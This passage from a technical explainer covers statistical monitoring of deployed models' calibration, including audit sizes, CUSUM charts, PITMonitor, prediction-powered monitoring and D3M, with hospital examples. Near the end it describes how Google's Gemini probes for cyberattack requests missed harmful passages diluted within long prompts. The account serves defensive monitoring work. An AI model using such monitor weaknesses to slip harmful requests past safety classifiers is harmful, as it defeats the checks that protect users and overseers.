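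| True coverage after the change | Distance from 90% | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.9 standard errors | 22% |
| 85% | 2.4 standard errors | 68% |
| 80% | 4.7 standard errors | 99% |

An audit would need about 1,500 questions to detect a fall in coverage to 88% four times out of five. The audit questions should also be separate from the ones used to set the threshold. With 200 calibration questions, the method places the threshold at the 181st score, so coverage on those questions is 90.5% by construction, regardless of coverage on other questions.

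Comparing the old and new models question by question makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old model covered 180 questions and the new one covers 173, a drop too small to trigger the alarm rule above. If eight questions lost coverage and only one gained it, the change is unlikely to be noise, because if losses and gains were equally likely, eight or more of the nine changes would be losses only 2% of the time. If 27 questions had lost coverage and 20 had gained it, the new model would still cover 173, but the evidence of a real change would be weak.

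For an estimator that gives probabilities, the operator can compare the number of right answers with the sum of the scores. If 150 answers have a score of 0.9 and 50 have a score of 0.5, the expected number right is 160 if the estimator is calibrated, with a standard deviation of about five. Finding only 150 right, two standard deviations below that, would be a warning of overconfidence. The operator should also make this comparison within each range of scores, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the total.

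If a language model grades the audit, the operator also needs to keep that judge fixed. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases mostly cancel when the same judge grades the model before and after a change. They won't cancel if the judge is also an API model and its provider has updated it between the two gradings. Regrading a few stored answers would reveal the update.

A fixed audit set can't detect changes in what users ask. Suppose half of the traffic moves to a new subject where coverage is 70%. Coverage across all traffic falls from 90% to 80%, but measured coverage on the audit set stays at 90% because the set contains none of the new questions. In the tax example, the audit would also miss the failure if its reference answers still used the old rates.

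The operator therefore also needs to grade a small random sample of live answers. If results get worse in both the audit and the live sample, the model has probably changed. If only the live sample gets worse, the cause is more likely to be new questions or new facts.

### A control chart for live answers

Graded live answers usually arrive a few at a time, so the operator needs a way to combine them. Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to detect small, persistent faults. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt it to calibration. The operator first chooses the kind of miscalibration to look for, using two numbers, $\delta$ and $\gamma$:

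$$\text{odds after the change} = \delta \times (\text{odds from the score})^{\gamma}$$

This is Platt scaling in different notation, with $\gamma$ as the slope. Let $p_t$ be the score of answer $t$ and $g_t$ the probability that the formula gives. Each graded answer then adds

$$W_t = \begin{cases}\ln(g_t/p_t) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln\bigl((1-g_t)/(1-p_t)\bigr) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

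to a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

The total starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The table shows the amounts for a chart designed to detect halved odds ($\delta = 1/2$, $\gamma = 1$).

| Score | Probability if the odds have halved | Added for a right answer | Added for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.41 | +0.29 |

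One wrong answer with a score of 0.9 raises the total by more than six right ones lower it. In the opening example, the amount added averages −0.03 per answer while the scores are calibrated, so the total stays near zero. After accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the average amount added rises to +0.13 and the total climbs steadily. Because the total can't go below zero, a long period of good results doesn't delay the alarm.

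Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation. At each step, they draw thousands of sets of outcomes as if the scores were calibrated and compute the total for each. They set the limit so that only a small share of the simulated totals, such as 1 in 200, exceeds it. Then they drop the totals above the limit and carry the rest into the next step. This keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at every step.

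With that 1-in-200 limit and one graded answer per step, the chart raised a false alarm after about 230 answers on average. When the researchers doubled or halved $\delta$ or $\gamma$, it raised an alarm after 28 to 43 answers. An operator who grades five answers a day would notice such a change in six to nine days, but would get a false alarm about every six or seven weeks. These results are somewhat optimistic, because each chart looked for exactly the change the researchers had made.

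In a test on images, researchers trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals, without any planes or birds, and recalibrated its scores. They monitored 3,500 similar images before adding planes and birds. The chart raised an alarm 32 images after the first of these could appear, even with a much stricter false-alarm limit of 1 in 100,000. But of four charts designed to detect different kinds of miscalibration, only two detected the change. An operator who doesn't know how calibration will fail should run several charts, and either accept more false alarms or set stricter limits.

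### Why daily testing cries wolf

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but repeating an ordinary significance test will raise one much sooner. If an operator tests calibration every day at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, each test has a 95% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them for a year is $0.95^{365}$, or about 7 in a billion, and the operator should expect about 18 false alarms. Reusing some of the same answers from day to day makes the tests less independent, but false alarms still accumulate.

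*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, a monitor whose chance of raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs. The method works like a series of bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the alarm level is $1/\alpha$.

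Each bet uses the position of the actual outcome within the model's predicted distribution:

1. Compute the share of the predicted distribution that lies at or below the outcome.
2. Rank this number among all the earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Before the next outcome arrives, bet more on the ranks that have been common so far. Multiply the stake by the payoff, $e_t$, which averages 1 if nothing has changed.
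4. Because the time of a possible change is unknown, spread the initial unit over every possible starting time.

If the share for starting time $t$ is $w_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, all the shares sum to 1 and the total winnings follow a simple rule:

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t)$$

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams in which a neural network predicted a number. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 outcomes for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the inputs and then spread. A common detector called ADWIN was faster (average delays of 27, 27 and 115 outcomes) and had fewer false alarms in these streams, but it has no guarantee over an unlimited period. Four other detectors, with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of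 the streams.

PITMonitor compares the model with its own past, unlike the CUSUM chart, which compares scores with outcomes. PITMonitor would therefore miss an estimator that had been overconfident by the same amount from the start, and it could raise an alarm when calibration improved. It also takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period, because the old data outweigh the new. With right-or-wrong grades, answers with the same score and outcome would tie in the ranking. Farran suggests breaking these ties at random.

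### Monitoring with few labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a second model's labels to reduce the number of human labels needed, as prediction-powered inference does for a single estimate of accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one true label and 15 unlabelled examples in each round. The monitor uses these to compute a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance.

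The guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the model-generated labels. Poor labels only make the monitor slower to detect that calibration has slipped. But the true labels must come from a random sample of current traffic.

In a question-answering test, Zhang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model harder questions from round 200 onwards, and its average loss passed the permitted level at round 280. A monitor that used both human and model-generated labels raised an alarm at about round 500, or at about round 450 when GPT-4.1 generated the labels. A monitor that used only human labels raised an alarm at about round 530. Adding several thousand model-generated labels therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by 30 to 80. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

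A monitor that averages the loss since deployment is also slow to react after a good start. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% for 1,000 rounds, then jumps to 50%. The average takes another 500 rounds to reach 30%. An operator could restart the monitor after each known update, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The loss determines what the monitor can detect. If the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the monitor tracks accuracy and can miss a change in calibration alone. Squared error, which the Brier score averages, would respond to such a change, but also to a change in ranking.

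### Monitoring with no labels

Monitors that use no labels must rely on assumptions instead. Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier methods of this kind make assumptions about how well calibrated the deployed model is, so using them to monitor calibration is circular. In a test on increasingly noisy images, one of these methods never raised an alarm, while the prediction-powered monitor raised one 160 rounds after the loss passed its limit.

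D3M, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, assumes instead that a harmful change makes plausible versions of the model disagree. It works in three stages:

1. Train the model with a last layer that gives a distribution over possible predictions for each input, not just one prediction.
2. On familiar data, draw many alternative sets of predictions. Record how far the most divergent set departs from the main predictions, and repeat this on many small samples to learn the normal range.
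3. Do the same with new, unlabelled inputs, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is above, say, 90% of the normal values.

The table shows how often D3M detected changes that were known to harm the model, with a 10% limit on false alarms.

| Test data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a new set of everyday images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
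| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 inputs. Collecting more inputs before each test therefore makes it more reliable but slower.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

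Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but it can't detect the change in tax rates, because the inputs and all the alternative predictions would stay the same. It could also miss errors that the alternative predictions share. This is a serious weakness for language models, since the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested usually repeated their confident errors in new samples. D3M also needs a special last layer in the model, so it can't be used on a closed model behind an API.

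### Experience in hospitals and at Google

Hospitals have monitored calibration for much longer than most users of language models have. Franck and colleagues' chart extends one that Steiner and colleagues introduced in 2000 to track surgical outcomes while allowing for how ill each patient was. Monitoring is easier in hospitals because they already record many outcomes, such as whether a patient survived, whereas few language model answers are graded in normal use.

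Long-term results from clinical models fit the pattern seen in language models. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted as the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors changed. In another study, of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, models that predicted deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year, then declined gradually until they needed retraining. A yearly check might have been enough there, but would be too infrequent for a language model whose provider updates it every month.

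A change in traffic can make a monitor less reliable even when the model stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. In a long prompt, a harmful passage may cover only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens dilutes it. Some probes that weighted the tokens raised too many false alarms on long prompts. A design that uses the highest-scoring tokens worked better. A correctness probe that averages over a long answer could have the same problem. Operators can easily log input and answer length to watch for such a change, since neither requires labels.

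Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their thresholds on data that differed from the test data, so their error rates partly reflect how much worse a fixed threshold performs on new traffic. They also sent uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a larger model. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the larger model alone. These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

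An operator who routes uncertain answers this way can track, at no extra expense, the share sent to the larger model. In the opening example, that share rose when accuracy fell. It wouldn't have changed if the new errors had still received high confidence scores, so the operator should also have the larger model or a person check a small random sample of the answers the system accepted with confidence.
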